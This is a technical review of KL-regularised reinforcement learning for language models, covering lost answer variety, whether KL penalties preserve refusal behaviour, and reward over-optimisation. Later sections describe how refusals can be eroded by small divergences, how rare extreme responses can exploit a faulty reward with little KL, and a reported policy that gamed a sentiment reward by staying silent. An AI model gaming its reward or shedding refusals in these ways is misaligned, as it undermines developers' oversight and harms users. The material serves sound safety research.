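Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong checker often makes a model's first answer more reliable but reduces the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts. Stiennon and colleagues expected a KL penalty to stop a policy from settling on one kind of output. Later researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents this and whether the direction of the KL matters.

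### Measuring variety

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, a program samples n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 16, Pass@8 is 77%. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) credits this unbiased formula to Chen and colleagues.

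Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first problem but never the second. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but Pass@8 is 99.6% for the first model and 50% for the second. Pass@k ignores differences between correct solutions, so a model that gives the same correct solution every time it attempts a problem still has a Pass@k of 100%.

The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, so four equally likely answers count as 4. On the three-answer prompt, this number is 2.5 for the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and 1.4 for the policy (0.9, 0.09, 0.01). If only A is correct, the drop reflects successful learning. If A and B are both correct, the effective number of correct answers falls from 1.9 to 1.4, which is a loss of variety among correct answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore counts only distinct methods among valid,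 correct solutions.

Sorting solutions by method is laborious. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) measures variety more simply, as the fraction of the equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem.

### The usual explanation

Textbooks illustrate the two directions of KL by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because a wider curve would put probability in the gap between them. Minimising the forward KL gives a wide curve that covers both, because the forward KL is very large when the curve misses a peak. This is why people call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

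Many researchers apply the same reasoning to language models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in RLVR to reverse KL and proposes approximating forward KL instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, give the same explanation and test a remedy in detail.

### Rehearsing the reference model's answers

Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL) first samples eight answers to every training question from the starting model. Questions the model almost always answers correctly go into a rehearsal set, each with a stored correct answer. The threshold is six correct answers out of eight for Llama and seven for Qwen. The other questions go into an exploration set, where the model trains on the reward with no KL penalty.

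On the rehearsal set, the loss is a divergence between the policy and the starting model. DPH-F uses forward KL, so its loss for a stored answer is log π_ref − log π. Since π_ref is fixed, the gradient is the same as in supervised training on that answer. DPH-JS uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KLs from each distribution to the average of the two. Training doesn't need the reference model in memory, because the program can compute the reference probabilities of the stored answers in advance.

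Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using questions from the Bird benchmark. They also tested it on Spider, which has databases from other domains, and on six mathematics benchmarks. "Greedy" is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token, and the mathematics column averages Pass@k scores with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

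| Training | Bird greedy | Bird Pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| DAPO with "reverse KL" | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

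Every method lowered Pass@16 on both SQL benchmarks. DPH-RL lost much less on Spider and almost nothing in mathematics, but on Bird it did about as well as the reverse KL run. Adding reverse KL to DAPO raised Pass@16 by about three points on Bird and four on Spider and lowered it only in mathematics, although the paper's abstract says that reverse KL "actively accelerates this decay".

The loss of variety also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average Pass@k rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with DAPO, with or without reverse KL. It rose more with DPH-F (70.4%) and DPH-JS (70.7%). For Llama, the average fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and 49.6% with reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with DPH-F and 54.2% with DPH-JS.

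Models trained with reverse KL or no KL solved about 85% of the SQL problems that the starting model had solved in eight attempts. Some of this loss would happen by chance even without training. If a model solves a problem one time in eight on average, it has a 66% chance of solving it again in another eight attempts. A fair comparison would include the starting model's score on a second set of attempts.

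Another test used a model built to write SQL solutions in five styles. After training with reverse KL, most of the 32 answers sampled per question were in a single style, while forward KL preserved several styles.

### Is it the divergence or the rehearsal?

DPH-RL changes more than the divergence. Unlike the reverse KL run, it takes easy questions out of reinforcement learning, drops the penalty on hard ones and repeatedly trains on stored correct answers. Li and colleagues describe DPH-F as a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old examples.

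Their ablations partly separate these changes. With the DPH-JS coefficient lowered from 0.2 to 0.01, rehearsal has little influence and the method is close to DAPO on the harder questions alone. Pass@16 was then 68.1% on Bird and 80.8% on Spider, compared with 69.0% and 76.7% for DAPO on all the questions, so splitting the data seems to have helped on Spider but not on Bird. With the coefficient back at 0.2, rehearsal added about four points on Bird and three on Spider.

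Using every question for both rehearsal and reinforcement learning gave the highest Pass@16, 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider. But greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

The best evidence on the direction of the KL comes from runs with α-divergences, a family that ranges from reverse KL to forward KL. These runs used the same split, stored answers and coefficient as DPH-F.

| Divergence | Bird Pass@16 | Spider Pass@16 |
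|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, close to reverse KL | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.8 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 |

The trend is consistent, but the strength of the penalty also changes along this family. Suppose the policy has cut a stored answer to 1% of its reference probability. That answer's weight in the loss gradient is 1 under forward KL but only 0.08 at α = 0.2. A larger coefficient might have narrowed the gap.

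The main experiments also stored only one answer per question. The forward KL loss on a single stored answer is lowest when the model always gives that answer, so it cannot directly preserve several solutions to the same question. Any preserved variety has to come from what the model learns across many questions.

### What the best policy preserves

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the direction of the KL is not the main cause of lost variety. The bell-curve example works only because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks, and a flexible enough distribution would match both peaks under either divergence. The paper therefore examines which policy would be best if training succeeded completely.

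Under a reverse KL penalty, the best policy π* satisfies, for any two responses,

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

When two answers earn equal rewards, their relative odds are those of the reference model, as in the earlier examples. Suppose two correct methods for a problem each earn a reward of 1. The reference model uses the common method half the time and the rare one once in 200 attempts, and its other answers are wrong.

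| Policy | Common method | Rare method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.0050 | 0.495 |
| Best with reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.728 | 0.0073 | 0.265 |
| Best with reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.00004 |
| Best with forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.0094 | 0.047 |

The common method remains 100 times as likely as the rare one in every row. Changing β or the direction of the KL affects how often the policy is wrong, but not this ratio.

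Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so the reference model already fails their test. Under the definition in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, training has not reduced diversity, because the proportions among correct answers are the same as before. With β = 0.1 and reverse KL, the chance that the rare method appears at least once in 64 attempts even rises from 27% to 47%. So when correct answers earn equal rewards, a KL penalty will not make them more varied than the reference model's.

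Unequal rewards can cause collapse under either definition. Under reverse KL with β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Even a difference of 0.01, perhaps from a length penalty, multiplies them by about 22,000.

Forward KL preserves lower-scoring methods better than reverse KL does, but they still lose nearly all their probability when β is small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, if the best method's reward exceeds every other method's by at least Δ, the others together keep a probability of at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the best method's probability under the reference model. With β = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, that is less than 1%.

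A KL-regularised policy gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference can produce, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that such a policy cannot collapse because these probabilities stay above zero, which is true only in a very weak sense.

### Changing the target

If the best policy is not varied enough, one option is to change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the good answers in a batch, MARA picks the one that the reference model considers most likely, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

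R(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

The extra reward cancels the reference model's preference, so the best policy under reverse KL makes all good answers equally likely. In the example above, the rare method needs an extra reward of β · log 100, which is only 0.0046 when β is 0.001.

In one test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run across several values of β and random seeds ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. But in theory, the best policy under the ordinary penalty keeps the base model's proportions of the two answers. Unless the base model almost never wrote 2, the runs that collapsed to one answer must have missed that policy, so its shape cannot fully explain the collapse.

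A stronger KL penalty can also preserve variety, provided the reference model has it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared KL penalties, with β between 0.001 and 0.3, with replaying verified solutions found during training, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. On the PantryPlan task, the starting model scored 0.91 for diversity among correct answers. Training with β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93 and a Pass@8 of 82.5%, while replay gave 0.56 and 79.7%. On the mathematics task MathIR, the same β gave more diversity than replay (0.10 against 0.04) but a much lower Pass@8 (20.7% against 81.6%).

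*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found a similar limit in theorem proving. When GRPO's KL coefficient was raised to 0.1, training no longer reduced the chance of finding a proof in many attempts, but that chance barely rose above the base model's. The paper suggests that training still did not make unlikely correct proofs more common.

### Why training misses the best policy

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the case where every answer earns a reward of either 0 or 1. As β goes to zero, the best policy with a reverse KL penalty approaches the reference model with all wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

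However, a real model may be unable to represent this distribution. Keeping many correct answers in the right proportions requires coordinating choices at every token, which is harder than learning to repeat one correct answer. As β shrinks, a small gain in accuracy comes to outweigh a large loss of variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. In the policy, the last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot reproduce the filtered model.

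| β | Effective number of sequences | What the policy produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 37% 000, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 63% 000, 20% 111, 14% 222 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 97% 000 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 99.6% 000 |

The filtered model has an effective number of about 7. Dymetman argues for minimising the forward KL from the filtered model to the policy, which rewards the policy for covering all the filtered model's answers. In this example, the best such policy keeps the variety but is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model.

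The model's limitations also do not explain the final collapse to 000. The policy can represent a mixture of 000, 111 and 222, which is always correct and is closer to the reference than 000 alone. The mixture therefore scores higher on the penalised objective, but gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman saw a similar failure with a less restricted policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution trained with a larger β greatly reduced that collapse, which suggests lowering β gradually instead of starting with a tiny value.

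Lochab and colleagues study how training without a KL penalty (β = 0) narrows a policy. The policy narrows because correct answers that are already common gain probability fastest. In a simulation with three correct answers, GRPO concentrated probability on the one that was most likely at the start. When all three started out equally likely, random differences in the first samples determined which answer that was.

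A small KL penalty can start to restore the balance between correct answers only when almost none of the policy's answers are wrong. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers equally often, but the policy now splits them 90% to 10%. With β = 0.001, exact gradients and no reward normalisation, the reward keeps widening the gap until only about one answer in 2,000 is wrong, and then the reverse KL penalty starts to narrow it. GRPO's normalisation delays this further when the penalty is in the loss, because it enlarges the reward gradient when mistakes are rare.

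In Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), Lochab and colleagues instead give low-probability correct answers a larger share of the total advantage. They trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO Pass@1 | UCPO Pass@1 | GRPO Pass@64 | UCPO Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
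| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO raised Pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points, with little loss in Pass@1 except on the smallest model. The largest gain the paper highlights, ten points on AIME 2024, is three extra problems out of 30. UCPO also raised the fraction of unique equations from 0.182 to 0.215. An entropy bonus lowered that fraction to 0.154, although it gave slightly higher Pass@64 than GRPO on all three models. Encouraging randomness in general did not produce more varied correct solutions by this measure.

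### Why GRPO's forward KL does not prevent the loss

For a single choice, the average gradient of k3 in GRPO's loss is the forward KL gradient, which should protect answers whose probability under the policy is falling toward zero. It often does not, because many recipes set β to zero or close to it and because those answers are missing from the policy's samples.

A one-token answer might have a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and 10⁻⁶ under the policy. When the policy samples it, k3 gives it a weight of about 100,000, but this happens only once in a million samples, so the weight averages about 0.1 per sample. A training run that samples 16 answers to the question on each of ten passes has only a 0.016% chance of ever sampling this one.

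Earlier, while the answer was still fairly common, it was sampled more often, but the penalty's pull on it was weaker. At a policy probability of 0.01, the k3 weight is 9. Multiplying by a β of 0.001 gives 0.009, far below a typical GRPO advantage of around 1. The pull reaches around 1 only when the answer's probability has fallen to about 10⁻⁴, and by then a group of 16 samples has a 0.16% chance of containing it.

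Sampling from the reference model solves this problem, because the answer then appears in one sample out of ten with a weight of 1, however unlikely the policy has made it. Estimating the average pull to within 10% takes about 900 samples from the reference model, compared with 100 million from the policy.

For a single token, the exact sum over the vocabulary also works. In a longer solution, however, the policy has to reach the point where that token would come next, and if it has stopped using a method's opening steps, it never reaches the later ones. Samples from the reference model include the whole solution, though a small stored set will still miss methods that the reference rarely uses.

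Li and colleagues' comparison may provide little evidence about reverse KL. They say that their "reverse KL" run follows the standard GRPO implementation, and they trained with verl, whose KL loss uses k3 by default. If they kept that default, the KL loss in that run already had, on average, the gradient of next-token forward KL. The main difference from DPH-F would then be that the run used samples from the policy, while DPH-F used stored samples from the reference model.

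## Whether the anchor preserves safety behaviour

A chat model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests before reinforcement learning on mathematics or code begins. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for diverging from that model, but whether this preserves the refusals depends first on which prompts are in the training set.

### Prompts outside the training set

The objective averages the KL over the training prompts. In a run on mathematics problems, the policy never receives a harmful request and so never samples a refusal. This is true for any estimator, placement of the penalty or value of β. Even the exact sum over the vocabulary is computed only at the positions in the sampled solutions.

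A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves its algebra can also change how it answers a harmful request. If training uses only mathematics prompts, the penalty is computed only on those prompts and does not measure that change. The penalty therefore preserves refusals only if staying close to the reference on mathematics also keeps the policy close to it on harmful requests.

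In their theory of RLHF, Tang and colleagues bound the damage from reward-model errors using two separate factors. One measures the mismatch between the prompts people send and the prompts in the reward model's training data, and the other measures the policy's distance from the reference. A KL penalty can reduce only the second. If people send a kind of prompt that the data never included, the bound no longer applies.

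A model can also change a lot on safety prompts while its KL on ordinary prompts stays low. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety with verifiable rewards, compares its trained model with the base model at each token position. The KL is high throughout the responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones. This change was intended, but an accidental loss of refusals could also fail to show up in a KL curve measured on mathematics problems.

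### One token out of thousands

Adding harmful requests to the training set brings them under the penalty, but a few nats are enough to remove a refusal. Suppose the reference begins its answer to such a request with a refusal token 99% of the time and otherwise begins to comply. If the policy refuses only half the time, the reverse KL at the first token is

0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats

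If the two models agree on every later token, this KL of 1.6 nats averages 0.0008 nats per token over a 2,000-token response. With β = 0.001, the penalty lowers the average reward on that prompt by 0.0016. If harmful requests make up 1% of the prompts, the change adds 0.016 nats to the average KL per response. Never refusing would raise the KL on the harmful prompt to only 4.6 nats, well within the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face recommends.

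A tight enough KL limit on a prompt does guarantee a minimum refusal rate for that prompt. The KL between whole responses is at least as large as the KL between the two outcomes, refusing and complying, so a policy that stays within 0.14 nats of this reference on the prompt must refuse at least 90% of the time. However, 0.14 nats is very little for a whole response, and limiting the average KL over many prompts does not keep each prompt within that limit.

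The reward can also outweigh the penalty. If a flawed reward model scores compliance one point above refusal and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of compliance by e¹⁰. Odds of 1:99 would become about 222:1.

A literature search found no study that compares KL estimators by their effect on refusals or other safety behaviour. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes the lack of earlier systematic work on how the estimators affect finished models. It tested estimators and placements, but its tests used mathematics and science questions. The gradients still show what to expect when the training prompts include a harmful request. The table gives the average push on the refusal token's logit (a positive push restores refusals) when the policy's refusal rate has fallen from 99% to 50% or to 1%.

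| Configuration | Refusal rate 50% | Refusal rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 1.15 | 0.09 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.66 | −0.89 |

The reverse KL gradient, from k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, is the strongest while refusals are still common. Once refusals have almost disappeared, k3 in the loss gives a stronger gradient on average, but only one sample in a hundred then contains a refusal. With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the refusal rate back up while it is above about 16%, because complying has the larger k3 value. Below that rate, refusing has the larger value, so the penalty pushes the rate down further.

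### How much of a refusal is in its first words

Real models behave somewhat like the one-token example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested Llama-2 and Gemma chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper also tested the base models, which had no safety training. Starting each of their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them start one.

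Qi and colleagues also measured the KL between the chat and base models at each position of a fixed set of harmful answers, and found that it was much higher in the first few tokens than later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. A model tends to continue a text the way it began, so the training gradient is small at later positions and most of the learning happens at the tokens that start the refusal.

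This pattern is common but not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but it trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. In that model, the divergence spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. A penalty on only the first few tokens would therefore miss much of its safety behaviour.

For models that do refuse in their first words, Qi and colleagues tried constraining those words more strongly. They derived a supervised fine-tuning loss from KL-regularised reinforcement learning and gave each position its own β: 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The loss gives less weight to a training token once its probability has risen above the original model's. For a token already ten times as likely as under the original model, the weight is 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β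 = 0.1.

The table shows the results, in percentages, of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of the model's responses to harmful instructions were harmful.

| Task | Harmful, ordinary loss | Harmful, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| SQL queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
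| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint preserved refusals even though the training data contained no harmful requests. A plausible reason is that the summary and query tasks teach a model to start answering immediately, even when it should refuse. Limiting the change in the opening tokens would weaken this habit on all requests. The benefit depended on the model, since Gemma's harmful rate never rose above 2.9% on these tasks even with the ordinary loss.

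### Protection that carries over to other prompts

Stronger evidence that a penalty's effect can carry over beyond the training examples comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns bad behaviour on one narrow task also behaves badly elsewhere. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to everyday questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. One version of the loss included a KL penalty towards the original model, calculated only on the training examples, with a coefficient of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the training field, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

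| Training field | General, no penalty | General, with KL | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by about 90%, although none of those questions was in the training data. It also reduced what the model learned from the data, so some of the protection may reflect less learning. But in the medical case, misalignment fell by 92% on general questions and by only 31% on medical ones, which suggests that the penalty does more than slow training. Each figure comes from a single run.

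The same penalty can block useful learning. In one test, Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three levels with swapped operators, while the penalised model stayed at 0% or 1%. But on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalised model scored slightly higher, at 44.6% compared with 41.6%.

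Kaczér and colleagues also measured how the penalty affects learning in reinforcement learning, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% with β = 0.1 and to 78.3% with β = 0.3. With β = 1, it fell to 61.3%. They did not measure misalignment in these runs, so the experiment does not show how well the penalty protects against it in reinforcement learning. Any protection may also end when the penalty is removed. They cite earlier work in which misalignment spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

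*RL's Razor* gives another reason to expect some carry-over, because it found that KL on a new task predicts forgetting on other tasks. The R² of 0.96 quoted earlier comes from a toy experiment that trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothing. In language models the R² was 0.71.

The toy task was also used to test whether keeping the KL small reduces forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the researchers could calculate which correct labelling kept the KL from the original network smallest. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forward KL predicted forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, with an R² of 0.96 compared with 0.93, so the penalty's direction may matter little for limiting forgetting.

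However, the reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty, and the models stayed close to the original because they trained on their own samples. The tests of the language models' older skills covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and code, but not refusals. Knowledge of many separate facts may be harder to erase than a refusal that depends on a few opening words. *Retaining by Doing* found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, and concludes that the relationship is "still not fully understood".

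### Safety after training on verifiable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, address RLVR directly and conclude that it maintains safety. In their theory, a model first picks a path for its response and then writes the tokens along it. Each path r has a fixed chance of success, g(r), and a fixed chance of being safe, s(r). The best policy under a reverse KL penalty is again the exponential tilt, here with a weight of w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) on each path. The average safety then changes by

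Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where both the covariance and the average are under the reference model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

This result applies to one prompt at a time, and only if the objective includes that prompt. Cho and colleagues suggest that independence holds when the reward is zero outside the target task. With zero reward, the reference model would be the best policy on a harmful request, but only if the KL penalty also covered that request. When training uses only mathematics prompts, the objective includes neither a reward nor a KL penalty for the harmful request, so every response to it is equally optimal.

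They also prove that the probability of a safe response can change by at most the square root of χ²(π*‖π_ref), even when success and safety are related. With a small β, this bound is often too loose to be useful. If the reference model solves a problem half the time and the best policy always solves it, the divergence is 1. The bound is then also 1, which is the entire range of a probability.

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two supervised models with their starting models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. According to a classifier, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training. Their own RLVR runs used small penalties, with β = 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

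The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails (the largest set, with 1,000 prompts) and accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 26.1 | 28.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR | 62.6 | 52.6 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
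| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR | 14.3 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR | 9.9 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 |

The clearest improvement was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few refusals to lose because it already answered most of the harmful prompts. The instruction-tuned models initially refused more of them, and their harmful rates rose. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond the standard errors of about one point, although its results on the four smaller sets hardly changed.

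The comparison with supervised training is also uneven, because the supervised models improved far more at mathematics. Their AIME scores rose by at least 40 points, while the RLVR model from the same starting point gained 3.4. A model that has changed less should keep more of its safety behaviour. A fairer test would compare checkpoints with equal gains in mathematics, as *RL's Razor* did for other skills.

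The study does not show that the KL penalty preserved safety. Cho and colleagues varied the training algorithm, the model size and the task, but never changed β or removed the penalty. Training on the policy's own samples could by itself explain why safety was retained.

### Raising β or adding prompts

OpenAI's InstructGPT team ran into a similar problem in 2022, when RLHF lowered their model's scores on several standard language tasks. They tried raising β, but this reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored reading comprehension on the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks. Mixing in updates on pretraining text worked better, because that text includes the kind of material that the model is forgetting, and the KL penalty applies only on the training prompts. *RL's Razor* cites the InstructGPT paper as evidence that KL regularisation reduces forgetting, but a stronger penalty helped less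 than the added text in that experiment.

The same approach can protect refusals. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a KL term that keeps the model close to the original aligned model on separate safety examples. It argues that training on the text of a refusal teaches only which tokens to write, while matching the original model's whole distribution also teaches which alternatives are unsafe and by how much. Like the rehearsal methods for preserving varied answers, this method applies the penalty to examples that the main task would never produce.

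In one method without a KL term, Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training data. They chose examples that were much more predictable to an aligned model than to deliberately misaligned ones, and excluded refusals, which made the model's answers less coherent. Adding 5% of such data reduced general misalignment by 94% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped operators.

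In GRPO, a KL penalty on safety prompts belongs in the loss. If it were in the reward and those prompts had no task reward, the penalty would be the only part of the reward that varied between answers, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel its coefficient β. The same cancellation happens when every answer to a question is correct.

### When the reward has extreme errors

On prompts it covers, the penalty is also meant to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that in some cases no limit on the KL is small enough to prevent this damage. They treat the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and ask how often the reference model produces responses with very large errors.

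Take a policy that behaves like the reference except that it gives a certain kind of response with probability α, where the reference gives it with a much smaller probability q. The KL is about

α · [log(α/q) − 1]

Let these be the responses with a reward above t, and set α = 1/t. The average reward then rises by about 1 or more. If q falls as slowly as 1/t³, the KL is 0.013 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000, so a policy can gain the same reward with arbitrarily little KL by using rarer and more extreme responses. Scaling α up can produce any average reward while the KL stays close to zero. The true value barely improves, because the policy behaves like the reference almost all the time.

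This happens when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that q falls more slowly than any exponential. If q instead falls as e⁻ᵗ, the KL stays close to 1 nat however large t is. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering β makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. It also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the language model was very unlikely to write the highest-scoring one. Using that sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by only about 0.02. The paper suggests that over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have come from errors that were related to the true value, which its positive result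 does not cover. A right-or-wrong checker gives a bounded reward, so the heavy-tailed failure cannot occur in standard RLVR.

The formula also shows that rare harmful responses can become much more common while the average KL stays small. A response that the reference would give once in a billion attempts can appear once in a thousand with a KL of only 0.013 nats.

### When the reference is an imitation

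A KL penalty can preserve only the safety that its reference already has. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that has learned to imitate people the developers trust. Good imitation makes KL(people‖reference) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy‖reference) small, but even together these don't limit KL(policy‖people). Suppose the reference takes some action once in a thousand times and the people never take it. If the policy copies the reference exactly, KL(policy‖reference) is zero but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

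Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which combines the predictions of every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler explanations more weight. When something new happens, the data do not rule out that people would respond by switching to some simple behaviour they have never shown before, so the imitator gives that behaviour a small but meaningful probability. A reward-maximising policy can wait for such an event and then switch to the new behaviour. The switch adds to the KL divergence once, and continuing the behaviour adds almost nothing more. The total added depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. It does not grow with how long the policy continues, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data.

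Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation with a student and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Instead of using a fixed β, they built the policy so that its total KL could not exceed 10 or 20 nats in a 256-token episode.

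At 20 nats of KL, the policy, acting as the teacher, learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns. After those, the reference model also gave silence a high probability, so each further silent turn added very little. At 10 nats, the policy moved towards the same behaviour but could not fully sustain it. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

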